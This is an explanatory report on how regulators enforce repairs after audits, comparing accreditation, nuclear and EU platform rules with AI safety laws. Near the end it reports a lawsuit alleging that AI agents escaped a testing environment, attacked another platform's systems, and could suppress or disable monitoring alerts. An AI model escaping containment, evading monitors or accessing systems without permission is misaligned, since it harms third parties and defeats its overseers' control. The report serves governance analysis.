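# Enforcing Remediation After AI Safety Audits Find Gaps

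## How does enforcement move in stages from a finding to closure?

An AI safety audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety rules, or whether those rules are good enough. If the audit finds a gap, the next steps can follow older practice, since regulators in quite different industries enforce repairs after an audit in much the same order. An auditor or inspector writes up a finding, which documents that the company does not meet a requirement or that a safeguard falls short. The company makes the repair and reports on it by a set date. The regulator then decides whether the gap is closed, checks later that the repair still works, and either ends the case or moves to harsher measures. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and then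 sketched three that could apply to AI developers. The three differ a lot in strictness, but all include corrective action plans (a developer's written list of repairs, with owners and dates) and some power of suspension.

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk in a frontier AI framework, also called a safety framework. For example, it might promise there to monitor what its models do when staff use them inside the company. An auditor might then find that some of that use goes unmonitored.

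### The general sequence

The auditor has the burden of proof at the start. It has to identify the developer's promise, show which systems the monitors miss, and say how long this has gone on. A precise finding is less likely to be mistaken, and it lets others check later whether the developer has fixed the gap. Any deadline at this stage applies to the auditor or the regulator, and if they miss it, the gap stays open while the developer has no obligation to fix it.

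The developer's response is mainly for catching the auditor's errors. For example, traffic that looked unwatched may run through a second monitor that the auditor never saw. The developer has to produce the evidence, since nobody else has it. If it accepts the finding, it submits a corrective action plan instead. If it doesn't respond, the finding should stand by default, because otherwise a company could delay a case by not answering.

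The developer next submits a focused report, due on a fixed date and limited to the gaps in question. The developer has to prove what it changed with logs or test results; a statement of intent is not enough. The narrow scope keeps an old gap from getting lost in a new general report. If the date passes with no report, the regulator can grant more time for a stated reason, or treat the gap as unrepaired and proceed to a decision.

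The regulator makes the final determination after hearing the developer. If it upholds a violation, it has to prove it well enough to survive an appeal. This step helps prevent the two sides from trading drafts for years. The regulator has to meet the deadline for this step, so the rules need to specify what applies until it decides, for instance whether the finding already counts against the developer.

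A repair can work on the day of the inspection and stop working a month later. For example, a product team might turn off the new monitor because it slows down their tool. Follow-up monitoring is meant to catch this. The developer keeps records showing that the repair still works, and the regulator samples them. If the developer misses a check, the regulator should be able to reopen the case without proving the original gap again.

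A finding can close only when the developer shows that it passes a test both sides knew beforehand. Without such a test, the regulator may close the finding too early under pressure, or never close it, and a developer that cannot get out of supervision has less reason to fix the problem. If the developer still fails the test at the final deadline, the regulator escalates to closer supervision, limits on what the company may do, or penalties. American accreditors, the US nuclear regulator and the European Commission already work to set deadlines, and the FRONTIER Act, a proposed US bill, would create them for AI developers.

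### US college accreditation

Private agencies accredit American colleges, and without accreditation a college's students cannot get federal aid. eCFR's *Title 34* (2024) describes accreditation as voluntary, non-federal peer review, but the federal government decides which agencies it recognises and what they must do when a college falls short. This arrangement is fairly close to US proposals for private, government-licensed AI assessors.

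Accreditors must follow the enforcement rule in 34 CFR 602.20, which FindLaw (2025) reproduces. When an accreditor finds that a college does not meet a standard, it must notify the college under a written policy and give it a written timeline for coming into compliance. The timeline must be reasonable given the finding and the college's mission, and the accreditor may add checkpoints. The limit is four years or 150 percent of the length of the college's longest programme, whichever is shorter. A college whose longest programme takes one year therefore gets at most 18 months, and a two-year college gets at most three years. A college with four-year degrees gets at most four years, because 150 percent would be six.

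Older federal rules set a lower maximum: 12 months if the longest programme ran for less than a year, 18 months if it ran for less than two years, and two years for anything longer. The replacement doubled the maximum for a college with four-year degrees, from two years to four. McCarthy, of the financial-aid administrators' association NASFAA, describes it as a way to give accreditors more autonomy over their time frames. The change could be a realistic allowance for problems that are hard to fix or a loosening of enforcement, and the rule text alone isn't enough to tell which.

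Before the deadline, the college files monitoring or compliance reports, which serve the same purpose as the focused report. The agency must have a written policy for approving or disapproving them, so a college does not meet the requirement merely by filing a report. Accreditors can set much shorter deadlines than the federal maximum. ACPE's *Identified Areas of Non Compliance*, the manual of a small accreditor of chaplaincy training, gives a programme no more than three months to answer a letter of non-compliance. The letter must explain what the programme has to demonstrate to return to compliance, and the accreditor announces the outcome within 30 days of the meeting at which it reviews the answer. The large college accreditors may well work differently.

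Extensions are the main weakness in these deadlines. An agency may exceed the four-year or 150 percent ceiling for good cause, under its own written policies. Under 602.18(d), it may also let a college stay out of compliance with some standards for up to three years, if it renews the decision annually, and may again allow more time for good cause (text on FindLaw). The Department of Education worked on changes to these rules in 2026. ACE's *The U.S. Department of Education's Proposal on Accreditation* (2026), a summary by a higher-education association, gives examples of good cause that are all outside the college's control: a natural disaster, an influx of students from a school that has closed, and a recession. Such a list is useful because it leaves out excuses like being busy with other work. The new rules would take effect on 1 July 2027 if the Department issued them in final form before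 1 November 2026.

If the college still does not comply by the deadline, the accreditor must take adverse action, which eCFR defines as denying, withdrawing, suspending, revoking or terminating accreditation, or something comparable. The accreditor may keep the accreditation in place long enough for current students to finish or transfer, and it may limit the action to the programme or campus that has the problem. It does not have to wait for the deadline in a serious case, because each agency must have a policy for immediate adverse action and use it when warranted.

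Between the reports and the loss of accreditation, agencies use probation and show-cause orders. A show-cause order shifts the burden of proof to the college, which has to argue why it should keep its accreditation. Under federal rules, when one accreditor puts a college on probation or takes adverse action, any other accreditor of that college must promptly review whether to do the same, according to the text in Northern Michigan University's *Accrediting Agencies*. Career Education Review explains that a college that resigns its accreditation while under a show-cause order loses eligibility for federal student aid for 24 months, just as if the agency had revoked the accreditation, unless the Department of Education finds reasonable cause for an exception. Without that provision, a college in trouble could switch to a more lenient accreditor. A regime in which AI developers choose their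 own licensed assessors would need a similar rule.

### The Reactor Oversight Process

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inspects US power reactors, sets out its procedure in far more detail than the accreditation rules do. Its Reactor Oversight Process begins when an inspector identifies a performance deficiency, meaning a failing by the company rather than the equipment fault it may cause. If a safety pump does not work because of a poor maintenance procedure, the inspector writes up the procedure. A screening step then removes minor deficiencies. In 2026 the NRC added numerical thresholds and standard questions to this step. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the NRC aims to judge more objectively and consistently which deficiencies are more than minor.

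Whatever survives the screening gets a colour. Under the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), the colour depends on how far the failing raised the yearly frequency of reactor core damage above the plant's normal level:

- Green: an increase of up to one in a million
- White: more than that, up to one in 100,000
- Yellow: more than that, up to one in 10,000
- Red: anything higher

If the poor pump procedure adds five in a million to the yearly chance of core damage, the finding is White. A parallel scale, ten times stricter, covers large early releases of radioactivity. The numerical thresholds do not apply in every area of inspection.

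An inspector cannot issue a finding of White or worse alone. The NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026) requires four managers to reach consensus on the colour and on any violation, and a persistent disagreement goes up the hierarchy. The NRC then sends the plant's owner a preliminary letter with its reasoning. The owner should say within 10 calendar days how it will respond and should complete the response within 40, either in writing or at a regulatory conference. The public may watch the conference unless the subject is security. There, the owner can present new facts, dispute the NRC's assumptions and describe immediate repairs, but the NRC leaves the detail of long-term repairs for a later meeting. This separation seems sound because it makes it harder for a company to get a milder judgment of what already happened by making promises about the future.

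If an owner declines to respond to a White, Yellow or Red letter, the preliminary colour becomes final and the owner gives up its right to appeal. When the NRC cannot yet tell which colour fits, it issues a preliminary "greater than Green" finding and lists the information it still needs. If the owner does not supply this in reasonable time, the panel decides on the best information available. The NRC's goal for its staff is to reach a final determination within 255 days of identifying a finding, but it accepts that complex findings can take longer.

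The final colour moves the plant along the Action Matrix, the NRC's table of graded responses. Under the NRC's manual chapter on reactor assessment (NRC, 2026), a White finding normally puts a plant in Column 2, one Yellow puts it in Column 3, and several Yellows or one Red put it in Column 4. A finding under appeal still counts until the NRC tells the owner in writing that it has changed the colour. If the owner identified a White finding itself, the plant stays in Column 1, which gives companies a reason to look for their own faults.

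Then comes a supplemental inspection, and this is the part with the most to offer AI regulators. For Column 2 plants, inspectors follow the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026). They need to satisfy themselves that the owner:

- understands the root and contributing causes
- has worked out how far the same fault exists elsewhere (the extent of condition) and how far the same cause could produce other faults (the extent of cause)
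- has made repairs that are prompt and effective
- has a plan of the same quality for any repairs still to come, with dates

Inspectors do not have to redo the owner's analysis, but they must do more than check that one exists. The NRC lists common errors in root-cause analysis, such as renaming the effect and calling it a cause, or citing the violation of a requirement as the cause of the problem. The owner also needs to set measures in advance for judging whether its repairs worked.

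The NRC can close a White finding before the owner has completed every repair, provided that the plan for the remaining fixes is good enough and each fix has an implementation date, which the NRC uses to schedule another inspection. But the owner has to satisfy all the objectives of the supplemental inspection. If it misses any, the finding stays open and the inspectors come back. Plants also report performance indicators each quarter, but an improved indicator is not enough to close a case. If a bad indicator recovers before the inspection, the NRC opens a substitute finding of the same colour to keep the plant in its current column. Because closure depends on the inspection and not on a calendar date, a plant whose owner is slow stays in its column under heavier supervision.

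Column 4 is harder to leave. After the inspection, the NRC records the owner's commitments in a confirmatory action letter, and the plant stays in Column 4 until the NRC has verified them, even if every original finding has closed. The NRC expects real improvement to take longer than several quarters, and it can continue some of the extra oversight for up to two years afterwards. If the NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the owner can or will protect the public, it places the plant in Column 5 and issues a shutdown order. This account comes from instructions to NRC staff, which describe how the system should run and are only weak evidence of how quickly owners make repairs.

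### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which regulates online platforms, provides two loosely connected tracks after an audit. A very large platform must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is negative or positive with comments, the auditor adds recommendations, and the platform has one month to adopt an audit implementation report on how it will carry them out. The platform may refuse a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative, so the first repair plan depends on the platform's own judgement. A negative opinion does not by itself open an enforcement case.

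On the other track, the European Commission investigates, sends preliminary findings, hears the company and adopts a non-compliance decision, often with a fine. If the breach concerns the special duties of very large platforms (Section 5 of Chapter III), the company comes under enhanced supervision and must submit an action plan sufficient to end or remedy the infringement. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, has a month to give an opinion on the plan. Under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, the Commission must take "utmost account" of that opinion. It then has another month to decide on the plan and set a deadline for carrying it out.

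The social network X was the first company to go through this process. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, which eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) records as the first non-compliance decision under the Act. The investigation took about two years, according to Alaphilippe's *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X but the EU Is Afraid* (2026). The Commission carried the burden of proof and had to search for its evidence. For instance, it calculated that human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application for X's paid "verified" badge, according to the text of the decision cited in Fabbri's *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026). The badge breach falls outside Section 5, and X's action plan covers only the other two breaches, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers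 who want public data.

The Board called the original version of that plan "overall inadequate", Pala (2026) reports in *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches*. The Commission accepted the plan anyway in mid-July 2026, after clarifying several points that X has to observe, and gave X six months to carry it out. An independent audit follows, and X must implement any recommendations in full, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. This is much stricter than the rule for the annual audit, which allows a company to refuse recommendations if it gives reasons. The process is also slow. X's six months end in mid-January 2027, and by Pala's account the audit report is due within six months of implementation, so the Commission may not see independent proof of repair until July 2027, some 19 months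 after the decision.

Temu, an online marketplace, is the closer parallel to an AI safety framework, because its breach was a bad risk assessment. The Commission found that Temu had relied on general information about e-commerce instead of evidence from its own platform, and supported this finding with test purchases in which many chargers failed basic safety checks. The Commission opened the case on 31 October 2024, issued preliminary findings in July 2025, fined Temu €200 million in May 2026, and required an action plan by 28 August 2026, according to The Paypers' *The European Commission fines Temu EUR 200 mln for DSA violations* (2026). The Commission has since accepted the plan. Temu now has four months to produce an interim risk assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*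 (2026). In the Act's short record, this assessment is the closest equivalent to a focused report, because it is an extra document, due outside the yearly cycle, that the Commission intends to use to make sure Temu carries out the plan.

A company can also settle. After preliminary findings in October 2025, Meta offered commitments on how users of Facebook and Instagram report illegal content, and the Commission made them binding with four months to comply. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that Meta must let users reach the reporting tool within two clicks, where they previously needed 11 to 20. Anyone with a phone can check this, whereas it is much harder to verify that a measure is "sufficient to remedy the infringement".

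By late 2026 the Commission had issued preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases and fined X, Temu and AliExpress, according to *Soziale Medien*, a report by the German regional news outlet inSüdthüringen. AliExpress's fine was €550 million. We can't calculate a failure rate from these figures, since other cases are still running and some end in settlements like Meta's. Critics call the Commission hesitant. It replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines.

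Outsiders have trouble judging who is right because the Commission did not publish the X decision. Without access to a finding, they cannot compare the repair with it. According to Alaphilippe, the Commission argued, among other things, that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. The text became public only when a committee of the US House of Representatives released it. The US regulator of audit firms, by contrast, publishes quality-control defects that a firm leaves uncorrected.

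### Deadlines and closure tests compared

| | US college accreditation | NRC Reactor Oversight Process | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's first response | Accreditor's own policy; up to 3 months at ACPE | 10 days to choose a form of response, 40 days to complete it | 1 month for the audit implementation report; about 3 months for Temu's action plan |
| Regulator's decision | Accreditor's own policy | Goal of 255 days from identification to final colour | About 19 months from opening to decision for Temu; then 1 month for the Board and 1 for the Commission to judge the plan |
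| Time to repair | 4 years or 150% of the longest programme, whichever is shorter; longer for good cause | No set date; the finding stays open until the owner passes the inspection | Case by case: 6 months for X, 4 months for Temu's interim assessment and for Meta's commitments |
| Closure test | College meets the standard again, in the accreditor's judgement | Owner satisfies every objective of the supplemental inspection | Measures end or remedy the infringement; for X, an independent audit as well |
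| If the repair fails | Accreditor must take adverse action | Heavier supervision, then orders, up to shutdown | Periodic penalty payments |

The systems are strict about different things. The NRC demands an answer quickly and sets a high standard for what counts as a repair, but it doesn't fix a date for the repair. Accreditors have a firm final deadline, at least on paper, and a mandatory consequence if it is missed, but the federal rule largely leaves the content of the test to them. The Commission has tight deadlines for judging a plan, but it took a year and a half or more to reach the point where X or Temu owed one.

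### Applying the stages to the monitoring gap

If the auditor in the example followed the NRC's practice, it would write up the failing that caused the gap. The unwatched traffic corresponds to the dead pump, and the deficiency behind it might be that staff can launch a new internal tool without telling the team that runs the monitors. The developer would then have 10 days to say whether it contests the finding and 40 to make its case. If it didn't respond, the finding would stand.

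Its focused report would have to answer the inspection questions. It would need to explain why the gap arose, and "we did not monitor this tool" would not be enough because it only restates the problem. It would also need to identify which other tools lack monitoring (extent of condition) and what else depends on the same missing notification, such as access controls or incident reporting (extent of cause). It would then list the repairs already in place and those still to come, with dates. The developer would also need a measure of success that an outsider can count, like Meta's two clicks. It could use the share of internal model activity that reaches a monitor and the share of planted test violations that the monitor catches.

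For the final determination, the regulator would check the report against the systems themselves and close the finding only if the developer had answered every question. One good month of coverage figures would not be enough, just as a recovered indicator is not enough to release a reactor from closer oversight. Follow-up inspections would take place on the dates in the developer's plan, and an independent audit some months later, as with X, would show whether the monitor was still running. If the developer failed, the regulator could restrict only the unmonitored tool, as accreditors can act against a single programme.

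AI regulators would find it difficult to copy the way the NRC grades severity. The NRC can put a number on the risk from a faulty procedure because it has risk models of each plant. Nobody has an accepted way to calculate how much an unmonitored internal tool adds to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. AI regulators would have to grade findings by rougher measures, such as the capability of the model involved, what it had access to and how long the gap lasted. The NRC does something similar when its numerical tools do not fit a case. Its staff can then use a separate procedure with qualitative criteria, though a panel normally has to approve this first.

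The mismatch in pace is worse. A reactor runs for decades with much the same equipment, and a college changes its degrees slowly, so a finding from last spring still describes the reactor or college being supervised. An AI developer can replace the model, the internal tools and the monitor itself within months. A determination that took 255 days might concern a system that no longer runs, and four years would be far too long. The solution is probably to attach the finding to the developer's process, so that it carries over to successor models, and to set deadlines in weeks.

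The older systems also have firmer standards to enforce. The NRC has revised its significance rules repeatedly since 2000, and in 2026 it was still adding thresholds because inspectors' judgements of what is more than minor were not consistent enough. An AI developer's framework is newer and usually vaguer, and the developer wrote it. The NRC also deals with standards that companies set for themselves. Under its *Significance Determination Process*, inspectors may drop an issue when the meaning of such a standard is unclear and would take a lot of work to settle, but only if the issue would have very low safety significance even on the inspector's reading. AI regulators could not safely copy this rule yet, because they would first need to know how severe the issue is.

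The Digital Services Act fits better because the services it regulates change quickly and its duties are broad. But its enforcement has been slow to reach repairs. Temu's action plan was due 22 months after the Commission opened its case. On the same schedule, a developer whose monitoring gap prompted a case in January 2027 would have to submit its plan in November 2028.

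## What do enacted AI laws require after an audit finds a gap?

As of late 2026, none of the main AI safety laws requires developers both to undergo an outside audit and to fix the problems it finds. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers from 2028, but it leaves repairs up to the developers. California and New York can fine a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but neither requires an audit. The European Commission can order repairs and take a model off the market, but the EU's AI Act doesn't require an outside audit either.

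### Illinois SB 315

Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

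The auditor checks compliance with section 10 only. That section covers the frontier AI framework, the reports that accompany new models, summaries of the risks from internal use, and a ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit does not cover them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as an annual audit of developers' compliance.

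Section 10 also obliges a developer to comply with its own framework, so this is a compliance audit: the auditor checks whether the developer has kept its promises, not whether they are good enough. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight, but the Act doesn't set a minimum standard for most of them. In the earlier example, a developer promised to monitor internal use and an auditor found tools that nobody monitored. An Illinois auditor could report this as a deviation. If the developer had promised only to "consider" monitoring, the auditor might have had no deviation to report.

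The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale and recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the responsible senior staff have real authority
- the audit's methods and the information reviewed
- the names of the audit staff and any conflicts of interest
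- the lead auditor's signature

The words "substantially" and "material" give the auditor a lot of discretion over what to report. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect real secrets, but they could leave the auditor with little evidence to show anyone who later wants to check whether the gap was fixed.

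Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the Act. The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. It could plausibly argue that a description of its unmonitored tools would help attackers. It is unclear whether the state would then see the full text, because officials can ask for access to the report only "with redactions". But another section exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to hold some.

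The 30-day limit for publishing is the only deadline that runs from the audit report. The Act doesn't require the developer to answer a finding, submit a corrective action plan or act on a recommendation, and no official has to decide whether the gap is closed. A developer that receives its report on 1 September 2028 must publish by 1 October, and then has no further audit duty until it hires an auditor for 2029. The next auditor doesn't have to check the previous year's recommendations, although a competent one presumably would.

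Companies must follow up more with employees who raise concerns than with auditors. If an employee with safety responsibilities anonymously reports a danger through the company's internal process, the company must send that person monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. It must also share the report with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The legislature could have applied the same procedure to audit findings by adding a sentence or two to the law.

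#### Penalties for the underlying breach

Under section 25, the Attorney General can sue a large developer that:

- fails to publish or transmit a required document
- makes a prohibited false statement
- fails to have the audit done
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Ignoring an auditor's recommendation is not a listed violation. The Act therefore penalizes the breach that the auditor found, and the developer is liable even if it fixed the breach the next day.

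A quick repair could still help the developer, because a court might treat a short gap as less severe. A gap that remains at the next audit might count as a second violation and expose the developer to the higher maximum penalty. But the Act doesn't specify whether one continuing failure is one violation or several, so the likely penalty is hard to estimate. Unlike the NRC's rules, the Act also doesn't explicitly reduce penalties for companies that find their own faults.

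The developer could also easily avoid fixing the gap by changing its framework, which it may do at any time. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Instead of extending its monitor to the missing tools, it could narrow its commitment to the tools it already monitors. The past breach would still count, but the next auditor would find nothing wrong. The main safeguard is public embarrassment, which depends on somebody comparing the two versions.

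The Act's one daily penalty applies to disclosure statements. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current statement listing the developer's owners, addresses and contacts. After notice and a hearing, the agency can charge $1,000 for each day that the statement is missing or that false information in it stays uncorrected. The agency can't charge a daily penalty for an open safety gap or order a developer to pause a model because of one.

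A reasonable argument for leaving repairs voluntary is that an Illinois auditor is a private firm that may have misunderstood the system, and the Act has no stage at which a regulator hears the developer's side. Binding recommendations would let that firm write rules for its client. The NRC avoids this by having its own managers decide after the owner has replied, and Illinois could do the same if its agency had the staff. From 2029, the agency must send legislators a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the Act.

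### California SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The Illinois law follows much the same template in its definitions, thresholds and structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 and can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including a developer's failure to comply with its own framework.

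California's SB 53 doesn't require an audit like the one in Illinois, and neither does New York law, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). California must therefore learn of a gap in some other way, such as from an incident report, a whistleblower or the developer's own publications. Once it has the evidence, it can ask a court for a penalty, but SB 53 doesn't provide for a repair plan or a deadline for the developer to comply again.

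### California SB 813 and AB 1405

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills in September 2026, and both regulate the assessors. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents SB 813 as the first state framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, though the bill's text is more modest than "landmark" suggests.

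The final version in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire an IVO, and failure to meet a standard under the law cannot be the sole basis for liability. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, funding and governance, but it does not have to list what it found at its clients.

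An IVO that finds the monitoring gap would thus have no official procedure to start. The finding might matter later if somebody sued the developer over harm. Under SB 813, the fact that an audit followed one of the law's standards is relevant in such a case but not conclusive. The developer would probably cite the audit as evidence of care. But the audit would probably help the plaintiff more than the developer if it had identified the gap that caused the harm and the developer had left that gap open.

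AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a public register may sell or conduct audits of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor's report must cover whether the company followed its internal safety standards. It must also describe, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, and identify which systems or evidence the auditor could not examine. These last two requirements make it a better starting point for a repair than the Illinois report.

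Under AB 1405, the audit report goes only to the company, which doesn't have to publish it, send it to the state or act on it. Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator could still find out later what the company knew.

Both laws are stricter with auditors who fall short. Under SB 813, the agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. The procedures must take into account failures to follow standards, misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. Under AB 1405, anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, it must give them written notice of its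 reasons and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the decision. The California Board of Accountancy, rather than the agency, investigates licensed accountants.

This subjects auditors to a short version of the staged process: a complaint, an investigation, notice, a chance to fix the problem, and a sanction that ends their right to audit. California has no equivalent process for the developers they audit.

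### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows SB 53. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The Act does not require audits, so it has no procedure for what happens after one.

A developer could still commission an audit voluntarily. But if the auditor found that the developer wasn't following its framework, the report would document a breach for which the state could fine the developer. This gives developers a reason to avoid voluntary audits, since a company that doesn't look for gaps produces less evidence against itself. Illinois reduces this problem by requiring every large developer to be audited.

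### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They don't have to hire an outside auditor, although the Act's voluntary code of practice calls for signatories to use independent evaluators in many cases. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office.

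Under Article 91, the Commission can request the provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, the deadline for replying and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. In the example, the Commission could ask for a list of internal tools and the records showing which ones the monitor covers.

**Evaluation (Article 92).** The AI Office can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult the European AI Board, which is made up of national representatives. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. This is the closest the Act comes to an outside audit, but the Commission has to start it and would have to interpret its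 power to evaluate a model broadly to cover how staff launch internal tools.

The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests information, access or repairs. The dialogue is optional and has no time limit. The provider can use it to correct mistakes, as a nuclear plant's owner can at a regulatory conference. Unlike that conference, the dialogue can also cover the details of long-term repairs.

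**Measures or commitments (Article 93).** The Commission can request three kinds of action:

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and the provider's representative in the EU
- mitigation of a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model from the market

Fixing the monitoring gap would probably count as mitigation, so the Commission would probably need to complete an evaluation before requiring it, which could take a while. Market withdrawal is a strong sanction but poorly suited to this gap, because a developer could withdraw a model from European customers and keep using it internally.

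The provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments during the dialogue. The Commission may make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This can produce a repair much faster than a contested case, as with Meta's settlement under the Digital Services Act. The danger is that the Commission closes the case based on a plan alone, since Article 93 doesn't require an independent audit or a later check that the plan worked.

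Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general market surveillance rules, including the right to be heard. The Commission must give its reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply before it imposes a measure, though it can act first in urgent cases.

**Fines (Article 101).** The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must send preliminary findings before it decides. It can fine a provider for the original infringement, for refusing to supply information or give access to the model, and for failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93. The last ground is the main difference from Illinois, because it makes failure to repair a separate offence. It is less clear whether breaking a commitment counts as failing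 to carry out a "requested" measure. The Commission could still fine the underlying infringement, and it must take commitments into account when it sets the amount.

The EU AI Act sets no deadline for the repair itself, so the Commission would have to set one case by case. Unlike the Digital Services Act, Article 101 does not let the Commission impose periodic penalty payments on a company that delays.

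These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission took about 19 months to reach a decision against Temu, and at that pace a case opened on the first day would lead to a fine in about March 2028. We could therefore infer little about how strict the Commission intends to be from four months without a fine. The Act doesn't require it to announce information requests or dialogues, so outsiders could easily miss its first steps.

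### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and that Trump called it "morally binding". If ignoring a bad audit report broke the accord, no court could make the signatory comply. Public pressure might still work, since the signatories are competitors and each has some interest in pointing out another's breach.

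The accord could also have an indirect legal effect. A company that falsely told the public it had repaired a gap might face a deception claim under ordinary consumer law. California is making a broadly similar claim against OpenAI over earlier statements on safety.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, over about two and a half days. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. It also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging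 Face told it about the attack days later.

The allegations are close to the monitoring gap in the example, but they also go beyond July. Bonta cites OpenAI's early October report that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint refers to more than 80 cases in which OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these incidents and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks.

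#### The claims and the orders sought

The first of the state's two legal claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its tests as strictly controlled and constantly overseen, and that OpenAI let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Lawyers more often use it against harms such as pollution. According to the International Business Times UK, the state argues that unsafe testing isn't valuable enough to society to justify the danger to companies, government bodies and ordinary people online. In its announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's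 Office argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property it acquired through unfair competition, and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also asks for $2,500 per proven violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements by the number of people they reached.

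#### OpenAI's reply and the stage of the case

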